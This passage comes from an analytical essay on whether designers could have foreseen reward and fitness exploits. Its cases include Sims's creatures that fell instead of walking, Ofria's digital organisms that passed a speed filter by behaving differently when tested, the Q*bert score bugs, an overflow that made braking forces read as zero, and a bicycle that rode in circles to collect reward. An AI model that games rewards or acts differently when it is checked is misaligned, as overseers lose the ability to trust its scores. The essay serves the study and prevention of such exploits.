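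Records weaken the inference further, because the outcome matters only as indirect evidence of what the designer knew. A critic who can read the reward function, the notes and the logs of earlier runs learns less from the exploit. The same invented numbers can illustrate this if we assume that any existing records show no warning signs.

| Share of real warning signs that would appear in the records | Chance that there were signs, before the exploit | Chance that there were signs, after the exploit |
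|---|---|---|
| No records | 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 5% | 43% |
| 99% | 1% | 13% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Unless the record of a designer's work is complete, an exploit is some evidence of negligence. The researchers behind the classic cases mostly reported the exploits themselves and described the rule that was at fault, so a critic can judge them largely from what they published. But a paper may leave out a forgotten trial run or a colleague's spoken warning, so the exploit is still some evidence against them. It is stronger evidence against a company that keeps its training logs private.

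Sanchirico's argument applies mainly to what this designer had seen or heard. A critic applying the competent-person standard can instead ask what anyone could have worked out from the reward function and the knowledge published at the time. The exploit provides little evidence on that question, which is also the one where hindsight most easily distorts the answer.

### A blind test for reward functions

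A fair test of whether a reward exploit was foreseeable would start with engineers who have never heard what happened. They would receive the reward function, the task description, the simulator's manual and the designer's records up to the start of training. They would list the exploits they expect, with a probability for each, and then spend a fixed budget on precautions at stated prices. A second group, assigned at random, would receive the same file plus an account of the exploit, and would say what a competent designer would have listed and bought.

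The difference between the two groups' answers measures hindsight bias, but whether the designer was at fault depends only on the first group, the engineers who see just the rule "one point whenever a parcel crosses the rim." The complaint against the designer is sound if most of them write down that a parcel could cross repeatedly and would pay $100 to count each parcel once, but not if only one in twenty does.

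The experiment needs several safeguards for its result to mean anything. An engineer who lists 60 possible exploits will probably include the real one, so the limit on list length has to be tight enough to force a choice. The file should be mixed with others whose reward functions caused no trouble, so that the engineers don't know there is something to find. Somebody who doesn't know which group wrote a list should judge whether an item matches the exploit. An item should count if it would have called for the same precaution, even if it leaves out details such as the corner of the bin. A third group could read about an exploit that never happened, as most of Fischhoff's students read a false ending. If they also find it obvious, the feeling of obviousness is very weak evidence that an exploit was foreseeable. And because every group sees all of the designer's records, knowing the outcome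 should add almost no legitimate evidence, which largely answers Sanchirico.

The test need not be large. By a standard power calculation, about 35 engineers in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as wide as the one in the drawbridge experiment. Detecting a gap half as wide would take about 125 in each group.

It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test on reward functions, or whether hindsight inflates the blame people place on AI developers. The evidence comes from wars, floods, railways, audits and operating theatres. Extending it to reward exploits is an inference, and the effect could well differ in size among people who write reward functions for a living.

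The famous exploits would make poor test material. Engineers in the field have heard about them, so hardly anyone could join the blind group. Changing the names would not help much, because an engineer who knows about one system that collected the same reward over and over will look for that in the next. Today this knowledge counts as notice, but the designers of the 1990s did not have it. A blind test with present-day engineers therefore shows what is foreseeable now. Its material would have to come from exploits that laboratories have not yet published, or from predictions that designers wrote down and dated before training began.

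## Evolved creatures that fell instead of walking, and their makers' surprise

For the older exploits, a critic's only evidence is the rule the designer wrote, the warnings published at the time, and the designer's later comments. Several of the best-known exploits come from digital evolution, which works much like animal breeding. A program generates a few hundred random designs and scores each one with a fitness function. It then replaces the low scorers with slightly altered copies of the high scorers, or with mixtures of two of them, and scores the new batch. After fifty or a hundred rounds, called generations, the best designs usually score far above anything in the first batch. The researcher never specifies how a design should earn its score.

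### Towers that toppled

In 1994 Karl Sims, who worked in computer graphics, published a set of virtual creatures that swam, walked, jumped and followed a light in a simulated world. Their bodies were rectangular blocks connected by joints, and a small network of computing units in each creature drove the joints. Sims used a program to evolve both the bodies and the networks. Earlier projects had evolved only the control systems, for stick figures whose shape a person had fixed.

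*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes with Sims among its many co-authors, reports that the first attempts at walking went wrong. Each creature spent ten simulated seconds on flat ground, with gravity and friction, and its fitness was its average speed over the ground. Sims hoped for limbs or snakelike movement, but he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over and picked up speed from the fall. Some of them somersaulted, which carried them further. He fixed the test by first running the simulation with the joints unpowered and the friction switched off, and scoring began only once the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go.

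A short calculation would have exposed the loophole. Stand a uniform tower of height h on the ground and let it topple, with friction holding its foot in place. Its centre of mass starts above the foot and ends halfway along the fallen tower, so it moves h/2 sideways. Spread over ten seconds, that gives an average speed of

(h/2) / 10 = h/20 metres per second.

A four-metre tower that falls over averages 0.2 metres per second, as much as a creature that crawls two metres during the ten-second test. A ten-metre tower averages 0.5. If it starts with a slight lean, it is flat on the ground after about three seconds and can lie still for the other seven. Because the score rises in proportion to height, breeding from the high scorers favours ever taller bodies. Tall bodies also have little competition early on, since few random assemblies of blocks can crawl.

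### Would anyone have done the sum?

The calculation needs only school physics, but a designer has to think of a tower first. One way to do that is to ask where a creature's energy could come from. In the walking test, it could come from the powered joints, the starting height of the body's mass, or errors in the simulated physics. The fitness function rewarded speed equally, whichever source it came from. A designer who had listed these sources would probably have noticed the starting height.

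Sims's finished design shows that he could reason about such exploits. In the swimming test he gave extra weight to speed near the end, so that steady movement beat a single push at the start. A fall is similar to that push, except that gravity supplies the force. He also measured distance from the starting point, so that swimming in circles would not earn a high score, and he rejected creatures with too many parts or with parts that stayed jammed inside one another. But it is unclear which of these guards Sims built in from the beginning and which he added after something went wrong. If he foresaw some of the exploits, they never happened, so there are no stories about them.

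A competent designer might still have missed the tower. They would have had little warning from earlier projects, which bred controllers for stick figures of fixed height. The swimming tests had no gravity, so nothing could fall in them. A critic who does the calculation today already knows which shape to check, whereas a designer in 1994 would have had to consider rolling, sliding, stretching, shaking and much else, most of which would have been harmless or even welcome.

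That affects whether the precaution was worth taking. A run of 100 generations with 300 creatures took around three hours on Sims's 32-processor supercomputer. Suppose, for simplicity, that an hour of the machine's time was worth as much as an hour of his. If there was a 10 per cent chance that towers would spoil a run, the expected loss was 18 minutes, so a five-minute calculation to check for towers was worth doing. But checking twenty possible tricks at five minutes each would have taken 100 minutes, and even if the whole list had a 50 per cent chance of saving a run, it would have saved only 90 minutes on average. With these invented figures, starting the run and looking at the winners is about as sensible as trying to work out every trick beforehand. Sims made many separate runs and inspected the most successful creatures from each, which would have made it easy to spot a tower that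 was falling instead of walking.

Sims did not say in 1994 whether the towers surprised him. He mentioned the problem only in passing, as something that a test on land may need to prevent. His web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, offers a reel of outtakes and calls the methods of cheating in them "unexpected", which is believable and fits the circumstances. There is little reason to blame him, since he was among the first to let bodies evolve freely, a mistake set him back only hours, and he caught this one himself.

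### Jumping without leaving the ground

Some years later, Peter Krčah of Charles University in Prague used a different simulator to breed creatures for jumping. Lehman and colleagues report that his first fitness function measured the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally the winner was a tall tower that stood still.

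Arithmetic also reveals this loophole. If the mass of a 15-centimetre creature is spread evenly, its centre of gravity starts at 7.5 centimetres, and a 7-centimetre jump raises it to 14.5. A motionless tower 29 centimetres tall has its centre of gravity at the same height, so a taller one would beat the jump without moving.

Krčah then changed the fitness function to measure the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A standing tower now scored nothing. But some of the new winners were again extremely tall, and their jumps seemed to have improved nearly tenfold. When Krčah watched them, he found that they did not jump at all. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks at the top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot into the air. Because the foot was the block being measured, a pole about 70 centimetres tall could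 score ten times as much by turning upside down as a creature that jumped 7 centimetres.

Krčah knew Sims's work. He opens his thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013 in the university's record), by saying that thirteen years have passed since Sims published it, which dates the sentence to about 2007. Taylor and Massey (2001), in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers for Physically Simulated Creatures*, wrote that few of their journal's readers could be unaware of Sims's creatures. They described several groups that had already rebuilt them on ordinary PCs, and warned of pitfalls in off-the-shelf physics software.

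Sims had published a warning that creatures on land can gain speed by simply falling over, and his remedy was to let them settle first. He used the remedy again that year, in contests where two creatures fought over a cube, to discourage them from just falling onto it. The warning applies only loosely to Krčah's still tower, which neither fell nor moved. Settling would not have removed the tower, since a tower on a broad base stays up. It might not have removed the pole either, if the pole could balance on a flat foot until it kicked.

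The other was Sims's own score for jumping, the maximum height above the ground of the creature's lowest part. If "lowest part" means whichever part is lowest at each moment, this measure prevents both exploits, because a standing tower always has a part on the ground, and so does an upended pole, whose head is on the ground while its foot is in the air. The code only has to find the lowest block at every time step instead of once at the start. But "lowest part" can also mean the part that was lowest at the start, in which case this is Krčah's second measure and fails in the same way.

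So Krčah had more warning than Sims. A published alternative would have prevented the still tower on either reading. By the time of the pole, he also knew from his own results that a tall body could score points for its height, and he had changed the measure to stop that. He foresaw this kind of exploit, but his precaution was too narrow. To see why, he would have had to ask how a tall body could raise its foot without jumping, and Sims's falling creatures suggested an answer. A careful colleague reading the new measure could well have found that answer, but could hardly have predicted the big head and the kick.

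Lehman and colleagues say that the tall bodies and huge scores surprised Krčah, but they don't say how he scored jumps afterwards. He looked at the creatures once he saw the scores, and he didn't report a tenfold improvement in jumping, so at most he could be blamed for wasting some computing.

### Ninety stories of surprise

Most of what is publicly known about these two cases, and about dozens like them, comes from that collection. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on digital-evolution mailing lists and received 90 submissions. They selected 32, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, and made their contributors co-authors. Such stories had previously spread mostly by word of mouth, in laboratories and as comic relief in talks, so the collection preserves first-hand accounts that might otherwise have been lost. It also describes most of the fitness functions precisely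 enough for readers to check them.

The paper needs more care as evidence about foreseeability. It defines surprise as seeing an outcome that differs significantly from what one expected, whether based on intuition, experience or theory, and acknowledges that this is a subjective experience. It also warns that hindsight bias may lead readers to discount the surprise, because many of the results are easy to understand afterwards, and asks them to give the original experimenters some leeway. It adds that experimenters are generally in a good position to report how surprised they were.

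The warning is justified, because knowing an ending reliably changes people's estimates in experiments. The collection itself makes the bias hard to avoid, since it tells the story of Sims's creatures under the heading "Why Walk When You Can Somersault?" Readers learn the ending before the fitness function, so they can't try to predict it. But hindsight bias does not show that any particular exploit was hard to foresee. Some exploits that look obvious afterwards were already obvious beforehand, and a general request for leeway doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

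We have little reason to doubt the experimenters' sincerity, and their actions often confirm their accounts. Krčah would not have used computing time on a second measure if he had expected a pole to defeat it. Memory is less reliable than such evidence, and Sims's anecdote appeared 24 years after the event. Hindsight bias would make the experimenters understate their surprise, though years of retelling a funny story may have led them to exaggerate it.

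Even sincere surprise doesn't show how often designers fail to foresee exploits, because the organisers were collecting only surprises. When a designer spots a loophole and rewrites the fitness function, the run goes as planned and leaves no story to submit. If designers in one field foresaw and closed 900 loopholes but missed 100, and designers in another foresaw none and missed 100, both fields could submit the same 90 stories. Many of the 32 anecdotes also aren't about exploits, but about legitimate solutions that were better than expected or digital organisms that happened to resemble living ones. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often researchers in the field are surprised. To settle whether exploits were foreseeable, it would also have to measure how often researchers changed a fitness function because they foresaw a problem.

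The same selection makes one designer's surprise weaker evidence about competent designers in general. If 100 competent people choose the same flawed measure and 80 notice the flaw in time, the other 20 will be honestly surprised, and only they will have a surprise to report. The farmer with the hayrick may have been honestly surprised by his fire too. An expert's surprise does show that expertise did not guarantee foresight, but it doesn't show that most experts would have been surprised.

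One anecdote is slightly better evidence because it involves a team. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were studying how neural networks can learn new things without losing what they already know. Their simulated animals had to learn which objects were food and which were poison, and the researchers changed the answer every generation so that it could not become innate. The best networks turned out to have almost no connections and to use little of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing whatever had happened last time. Randomising the order solved the problem. Three researchers, two of them with other stories in the collection, had overlooked a regularity in their own procedure. But psychologists routinely randomise the order of trials in their experiments to prevent this, so one of them might have caught it.

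Lehman and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for surprise. It is a well-known result in computer science that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them. Like Matthias's argument about learning machines, this mostly concerns how an exploit works, but the calculation about the tower can be done without a simulation.

Some of the paper's remarks count against giving designers leeway. It calls the gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". It also says that experienced researchers regard this gap as common knowledge and develop better intuitions about it, though even they still get comical results in new simulations. Social scientists had a version of the idea before Sims began. Campbell's law, from the 1970s, holds that a measure of social performance becomes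 corrupted once people are under pressure to score well on it.

This was a very general warning. It would not have led Sims to worry about towers, but it was reason enough to look at what had earned a high score before reporting it. The paper recommends that researchers regularly watch their simulated solutions and make a habit of going through a design as an adversary would, looking for ways to exploit it.

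Whether designers had this warning depended on the date and their place in the field. Someone with ten years in a digital-evolution laboratory had heard the stories, but a newcomer who learned from journals had not, because articles usually reported only the final successful experiment. Lehman and colleagues say the phenomenon was absent from the academic literature. That is slightly too strong, since Sims had published his warning about falling creatures in 1994, but it was a single remark in the description of a method and easy to miss. Since 2018, newcomers have had 32 anecdotes to read, so they have less excuse for not knowing.

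### Organisms that "played dead"

The digital organisms in Charles Ofria's experiment, also in the collection, were small programs that copied themselves. The experiment had no conventional fitness function, and the fastest copiers became the most numerous. Programs could run faster, and so copy themselves faster, by performing certain computing tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with a high mutation rate, so he needed to stop them from simply getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how quickly the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

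Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. After some confusion, Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, while the inputs in the main environment varied. Mutants that stopped copying when they received the test inputs looked harmless and survived, then copied at full speed in the main environment. Lehman and colleagues compare them to animals that play dead in front of a predator.

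Ofria changed the test to draw its inputs from the same random distribution as the main environment. That helped, but copying rates kept rising. Some organisms now performed the useful tasks only part of the time, at random. One that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test by not performing it, and then benefited afterwards. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, as the experiment ran, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

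The loophole in the first filter is fairly easy to describe in advance. If a test always looks the same, an organism can pass by behaving differently only in the test. A designer who asked how a fast copier could survive the filter had a reasonable chance of finding that answer, and varying the inputs would have taken little effort. The random strategy is harder to foresee, and repeating the test, the obvious precaution, is less effective than it looks. If the system had tested every mutant ten times, an organism that performs the task half the time would pass all ten tests only once in 1,024 attempts. But one that performs it a tenth of the time would still pass about 35 per cent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Its gain in speed is smaller, but still enough for it to spread over many generations.

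Ofria's surprise is more convincing than the surprise in most of the stories, because he built the filter solely to keep copying rates level, and a rise ruined the experiment. He had foreseen that faster organisms would take over if he let them but, like Krčah, missed a way around his own precaution. He was also measuring copying rates, so the failure showed in his data.

### Sixty carbon atoms in one place

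In the remaining case, the people involved disagreed about whose mistake it was. William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with a group of physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, such as the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The physicists had a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms, which served as the fitness function, with lower energy scoring better. The program soon found arrangements with very low energy by putting all the atoms at the same point in space.

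According to Lehman and colleagues, the irritated physicists asked why the genetic algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught that case. The physicists patched the model so that atoms could no longer occupy the same position. The next run again produced excellent energies by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

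A toy model shows why atoms at the same point can score so well. In this model, every pair of atoms at bonding distance or closer lowers the energy by one unit, and nothing pushes atoms apart. Each of the 60 atoms in a buckyball has three neighbours, which makes 90 bonded pairs and an energy of −90. If all 60 atoms sit at one point, every possible pair counts, which makes 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 pairs and an energy of −1,770. The real model was certainly more refined, but it must have lacked a strong enough penalty at very short distances.

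The physicists' best defence is that their model had a good record. The factory with the cyanide bath won its case partly on such a record, but its covers had been used in the same way for twenty years before something went wrong. Physicists presumably test a model of carbon on arrangements that carbon might adopt, and none would bother to compute the energy of 60 atoms in one place. A search for the lowest energy can reach any arrangement to which the model gives a low energy, including ones nobody has checked, and a good record on realistic arrangements is little evidence that the model is right about those.

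Punch's team could say that they knew nothing about carbon and had to trust the physicists. But if the collection is right about what experienced researchers know, someone on the team should have expected the program to find any weak spot in the model, and could have warned the physicists.

Other cases in the collection show the same split between people who know the subject and people who know the method. A program that designed lenses met the formal specification twice as well as the best earlier designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Another program used a standard criterion from geology to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of explosions. It scored very well by proposing chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, which an expert said nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept. Lehman and colleagues explain that experts don't think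 to rule out such solutions because they find them so ridiculous. An expert who recognises an absurd answer at once may therefore be poor at listing absurd answers in advance.

The two groups in the carbon project chose the fitness function together, so neither could blame the other. They could also easily have tested it together beforehand by putting two atoms at the same point and reading off the energy. The test takes a minute, the programmers had reason to want the number, and any of the physicists could have said whether it was wrong.

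## Q*bert and other exploits of unknown software bugs

A one-minute test with two atoms would have exposed the flaw in the carbon project, but no such test exists for a software bug that nobody knows about. The best-known exploit of such a bug comes from Q*bert, an arcade game of the early 1980s in which the player completes a level by hopping around a pyramid of cubes to change the colour of each one while avoiding enemies.

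In *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter trained neural networks to play eight Atari games, including Q*bert, to test whether a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s could compete with a newer one from OpenAI. In each round, their program made 798 slightly altered copies of a network, had each copy play one game, and blended the best 50 into the next network. The reward was the game's own score, so any bug that raised the score also raised the reward.

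### Two exploits in one game

In one Q*bert solution, the agent (the program playing the game) collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is beside it, then jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows and dies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the agent loses a life but earns enough points from the kill to gain another, so it can keep doing this. Lehman and colleagues, whose collection includes this story, say instead that the game fails to count the jump as a lost life, and that this was a known bug.

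If the Freiburg account is right, anyone could have found the exploit by comparing the points for killing an enemy with the points needed for an extra life. If the other account is right, the team would have needed to hear about the bug, and the collection doesn't say who knew of it or where they had reported it. A remark on a fan forum would hardly count as notice to machine-learning researchers. But on either account, the team could have discovered the exploit, perhaps by spending an afternoon with somebody who knew the game well.

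The other exploit was much harder to find. After finishing the first level, the agent hopped around, apparently at random. The game stayed on that level, the platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points by the time limit. The previous best was around 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that they did not know why this happened. According to Lehman and colleagues, the bug was previously unknown, even to the original developers of Q*bert, despite decades of play.

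The developers' ignorance of the bug is only limited evidence that it was unforeseeable, because they had written a different version of the game, which may not contain it. The search's low success rate is stronger evidence. Of the three main training runs on Q*bert, only one produced the high scores that come from the bug, and three runs with OpenAI's method produced none. Even the successful network triggered the bug in only about 8 of its 30 test games. Each run used 400 processors for ten hours, and even a thousand rounds of training would mean about 800,000 games. To find the bug in advance, the team would have had to do something very like the experiment itself, so they did not neglect an easier precaution.

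The team looked at how the network had earned its score. They posted videos of both exploits and reported that most of the test games had gone badly. Their table also gives reason to distrust the average score of 263,242, because the standard deviation was 433,050. Eight games at 960,000 points and 22 at 10,000 would give almost exactly that average. Someone who compared only averages would conclude that the old method was twenty times better at Q*bert than OpenAI's, whose best run averaged 12,775. Chrabaszcz and colleagues avoided this mistake by using a statistical test that compares ranks, so a million-point game counted no more than any other game that beat OpenAI's scores.

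### Energy from nowhere

Besides the towers that fell over, Sims's virtual creatures included some that exploited bugs. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator at first calculated movement with Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and assumes speeds and forces stay constant during each. This worked well for ordinary motion, but errors built up when something moved fast. Some swimming creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds.

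A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring shows where the energy came from. It should keep the same energy forever, but each step of Euler's method multiplies its energy by

1 + (hω)²,

where h is the length of the step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4 per cent in energy every second. A weight that bounces ten times a second has about 51 times as much energy after one second. A fitness function that rewards speed will therefore favour rapid twitching.

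Numerical analysts understood this weakness long before 1994, and a competent designer would have known that Euler's method was crude, but shorter steps take more computing time. Halving the step roughly halves the rate at which false energy builds up, but could almost double the length of a three-hour run. It was reasonable to start with the faster method and look at the winners.

When Sims bred creatures for jumping, they exploited an error in the collision code that he could not have learned about from a textbook. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air.

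An energy check would have caught both exploits. The simulator could add the work done by the joints to the energy from the creature's starting height, and flag any creature that had more energy than the total. This takes a few lines of code, and the programmer doesn't need to know where the bug is. In the terms used earlier, the kind of event is a creature gaining energy from nowhere, and the twitching and the colliding corners are only the manner in which it happens.

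Years later, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The winners shrank to a few cells, so their undersides sank into the ground between these long steps, and the simulator pushed them back out with a force that propelled them. The team fixed this by damping contact with the ground, raising the minimum size and changing how the simulator chose its time steps. They had less excuse than Sims, because Taylor and Massey had already published their warning about physics software, and the energy check would have worked here too.

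### The aircraft that stopped without any force

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a Swedish software researcher, was evolving programs to control the brakes that bring aircraft to a halt when they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the program varies the pressure on the drums. Feldt wanted to produce many different programs for the same job (Feldt, 1998). If they failed in different situations, several could run together and outvote a faulty one. He developed 80 programs and tested them on 10,000 cases.

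Lehman and colleagues say that Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but he almost immediately had programs that stopped even heavy bombers nearly perfectly. The programs applied a force so large that its value overflowed, meaning it was too big for the memory the simulator set aside for it. A counter with 16 binary digits, for example, can go up to 65,535, and adding one more returns it to zero. The simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero and therefore rated the landing as perfectly gentle.

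Programmers had known about overflow for decades, and they were reminded of it in June 1996, when the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because a number in its guidance software had overflowed. The usual protection is a range check, a line or two of code that stops the program when a value is too large. Feldt worked on software reliability, so he must have known of this kind of error, which makes him easier to blame than the Freiburg team.

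In his defence, ordinary landings would not produce such forces, and no human engineer would write a controller that did. Overflow was also one of many possible errors, including wrong units, wrong signs and divisions by zero, and each needs its own check. But a range check on the forces would have taken little effort and would have prevented this exploit. A strict critic could fairly say he should have included it, though I doubt most programmers of research simulators at the time would have done so.

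Feldt distrusted the excellent scores and looked for a bug in the evolutionary program. He found none, so he turned to the simulator, where he traced the error to the calculation of the force when the hook catches the cable. The result was physically impossible, because stopping an aircraft that lands at 70 metres per second within 100 metres takes a large force. The aircraft must slow down by an average of 24.5 metres per second every second, about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity.

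He later made use of what had gone wrong. His thesis abstract, reproduced in Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, recommends such methods for exploring requirements and tests early in a software project. Lehman and colleagues count this work among the beginnings of a field that uses automated search to improve software. Since then, designers have had less excuse for surprise when a search finds bugs, because some engineers use search for that purpose.

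### A duty to predict and a duty to inspect

Feldt had two separate duties, to predict and to inspect. Before training, a designer should consider what kinds of exploit are likely and prevent those that are easy enough to prevent. After training, the designer should find out how the system earned its score before relying on it.

Under the Hand formula, a designer can meet the duty to predict but breach the duty to inspect, because the score changes the probability of an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a braking simulator has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious scoring error. If it does, half of all training runs will exploit the error and score almost perfectly in the first few generations. If it doesn't, only 1 per cent of runs will succeed so quickly. Publishing a false result would cost $10,000, and auditing the simulator would cost $2,000.

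Before training, the chance of a false success is 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent. The expected loss is $250, so it is reasonable to skip the audit. Then the near-perfect scores arrive, and the chance that they are false becomes

0.025 / (0.025 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%.

The scores have raised the expected loss to about $7,200. The same $2,000 audit is now worth paying for, and publishing without it would be negligent, even though the designer still knows nothing about overflow in this simulator.

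This also helps with the question of whether such exploits are foreseeable. A critic can say that every simulator has bugs and that a search will find them. Lehman and colleagues treat this as a common experience, and it was good advice even in the 1990s. But it doesn't tell a designer where to look, so a defender can rightly reply that the particular exploit was hard to predict, as the factory could about the cyanide bath. The critic is still right that designers can catch exploits by inspection, because, as with the parcel arm, a short look at a recording can reveal an exploit wherever the bug is. A Q*bert game that lasts until the Freiburg time limit has 100,000 frames, which take about 28 minutes to watch at normal speed.

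Hindsight bias is less of a problem when a critic asks whether the Freiburg team should have looked into the score than when the critic asks whether it should have predicted the blinking platforms. Judging the prediction fairly requires ignoring the million points, but the team had seen them by the time it could have looked into the score, so the critic can take them into account there. Some bias remains, since the score looks more suspicious once we know it came from a bug.

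A suspicious result can also be a genuine discovery. Lehman and colleagues describe a system, built by Babak Hodjat, that solved a logic problem with what seemed to be too few rules. The experimenters suspected a bug, but the solution passed when they tested it on every possible case. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them. An experimenter's duty is to investigate such results.

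### Hide-and-seek

In most of these stories, we know only that the designer was surprised. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) also describes what the researchers had expected. At OpenAI, they trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score. No agent earned points directly for touching a box or ramp.

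The hiders learned to build forts from boxes, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the arena. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that none of this surprised the team, who had predicted the forts. Baker and colleagues believed locking the ramps would be the final stage. But after about 380 million games, the seekers began moving a box next to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box, and riding it to the fort. The hiders eventually locked the boxes as well.

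A person standing on a crate can't move it by pulling on it, because their feet push back against it. In the simulation, though, agents could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't on the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The team had chosen this movement rule, so unlike the Freiburg team, they didn't need to find a hidden bug in someone else's program to foresee the exploit. A reviewer might well have noticed that the rule worked in mid-air, but it would have been harder to see what it allowed when combined with grabbing and locked ramps.

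The OpenAI team knew about exploits in general and cited the collection by Lehman and colleagues. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways. Packt Hub relays some examples. Hiders used errors in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running at a ramp against a wall at the right angle. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away endlessly. The final version deducts ten points for going too far outside, but it is unclear whether the team added this penalty before or after seeing hiders run away.

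Knowing all this did not make the team good at predicting particular strategies. In another version of the game, hiders had to protect food from seekers who could not move during the first half. The team expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and boxed them in, which Baker and colleagues call "completely surprising". This strategy required no bug, and a person reading the rules could have thought of it.

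The hide-and-seek agents also show that one inspection may not be enough. They had learned to lock the ramps after roughly 110 million games, so anyone who last checked them at 200 million would have missed the box riding. A designer who keeps training a system after inspecting it needs to inspect it again before relying on the new version.

Baker and colleagues did look, and they explained the loophole in their paper. In their summary, they still count box riding and the defence against it as two of the six stages of strategy, but in their discussion they list box riding among the unwanted exploits of small inaccuracies. The evidence supports four stages for agents learning under realistic physics.

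### Exploits too small to notice

Most of these exploits were easy to notice. The Q*bert score was about forty times the previous record, and Sims's swimmers moved at impossible speeds. If Euler's method had made a swimmer only 5 per cent faster, someone watching it would probably have seen nothing wrong, and the story would not have been told. Missing such a small effect by eye would not be negligent. An automatic check on energy could detect it, and whether a designer should have included one depends on how much effort it would have taken and how much the result mattered.

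## The bicycle and the racing boat that went in circles

Some exploits depend on a simulator bug, which could be anywhere in thousands of lines of code. Others need only a loophole in the reward function, which is often just a few lines that the designer can read before training starts, so critics have a stronger case that the designer should have foreseen them. Two of the best known involve vehicles that went in circles, a simulated bicycle in 1998 and a racing boat in 2016. Between those dates, three researchers worked out how to prevent this kind of exploit, so the people who trained the boat had much more warning than those who trained the bicycle.

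### A bicycle that never stopped making progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. A reward only for arriving would have taught the program almost nothing, because an untrained program acting at random would hardly ever ride that far in the right direction.

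They therefore borrowed an idea from animal training called shaping. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains it with an animal that has to press a lever for food. The trainer feeds the animal for approaching the lever instead of waiting for it to press the lever by accident. In reinforcement learning, the designer supplements the reward for the task itself with small rewards for progress.

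In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. According to their account, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the bicycle rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The reward function rewarded this behaviour. Some retellings make it look sillier than it was. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes "small circles", but a circle with a radius of 50 metres is 314 metres around, so a short stretch of the ride would have looked sensible.

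A simplified version shows why the bicycle gained reward by circling. Suppose the bicycle is on a grid of streets, ten blocks from a goal to the north-east. Each one-block step earns 1 point if it brings the bicycle nearer to the goal and nothing if it takes it further away. The bicycle rides one block north, one east, one south and one west, returning to where it began. The first two steps earn a point each and the last two lose none, so every lap earns 2 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 10 points, the same as five laps, so the bicycle can earn more by riding six or more laps.

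A large reward at the goal may not stop the circling. If arriving earns another 100 points, the direct ride is worth 110, and circling overtakes it on the 56th lap. Most learning programs also discount the future, multiplying a reward by a factor γ (gamma), slightly below 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, circling forever is worth about 50 points and the direct ride about 101, so a program that had learned the value of both would ride to the goal. With γ = 0.999, circling is worth about 500 and the direct ride 109. In both cases, a program early in training is likely to discover circling long before it reaches the goal.

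A real bicycle turns gradually, but the result is similar. Suppose the reward is proportional to the metres gained. On each lap of a circle of radius r, the bicycle rides 2πr metres and gains about 2r metres during the half that heads towards the goal. The ratio is 1/π, so a metre of circling earns about 32 per cent as much as a metre ridden straight at the goal, whatever the radius. Ten laps with a radius of 50 metres, or 25 laps with a radius of 20 metres, earn as much as riding the whole kilometre to the goal.

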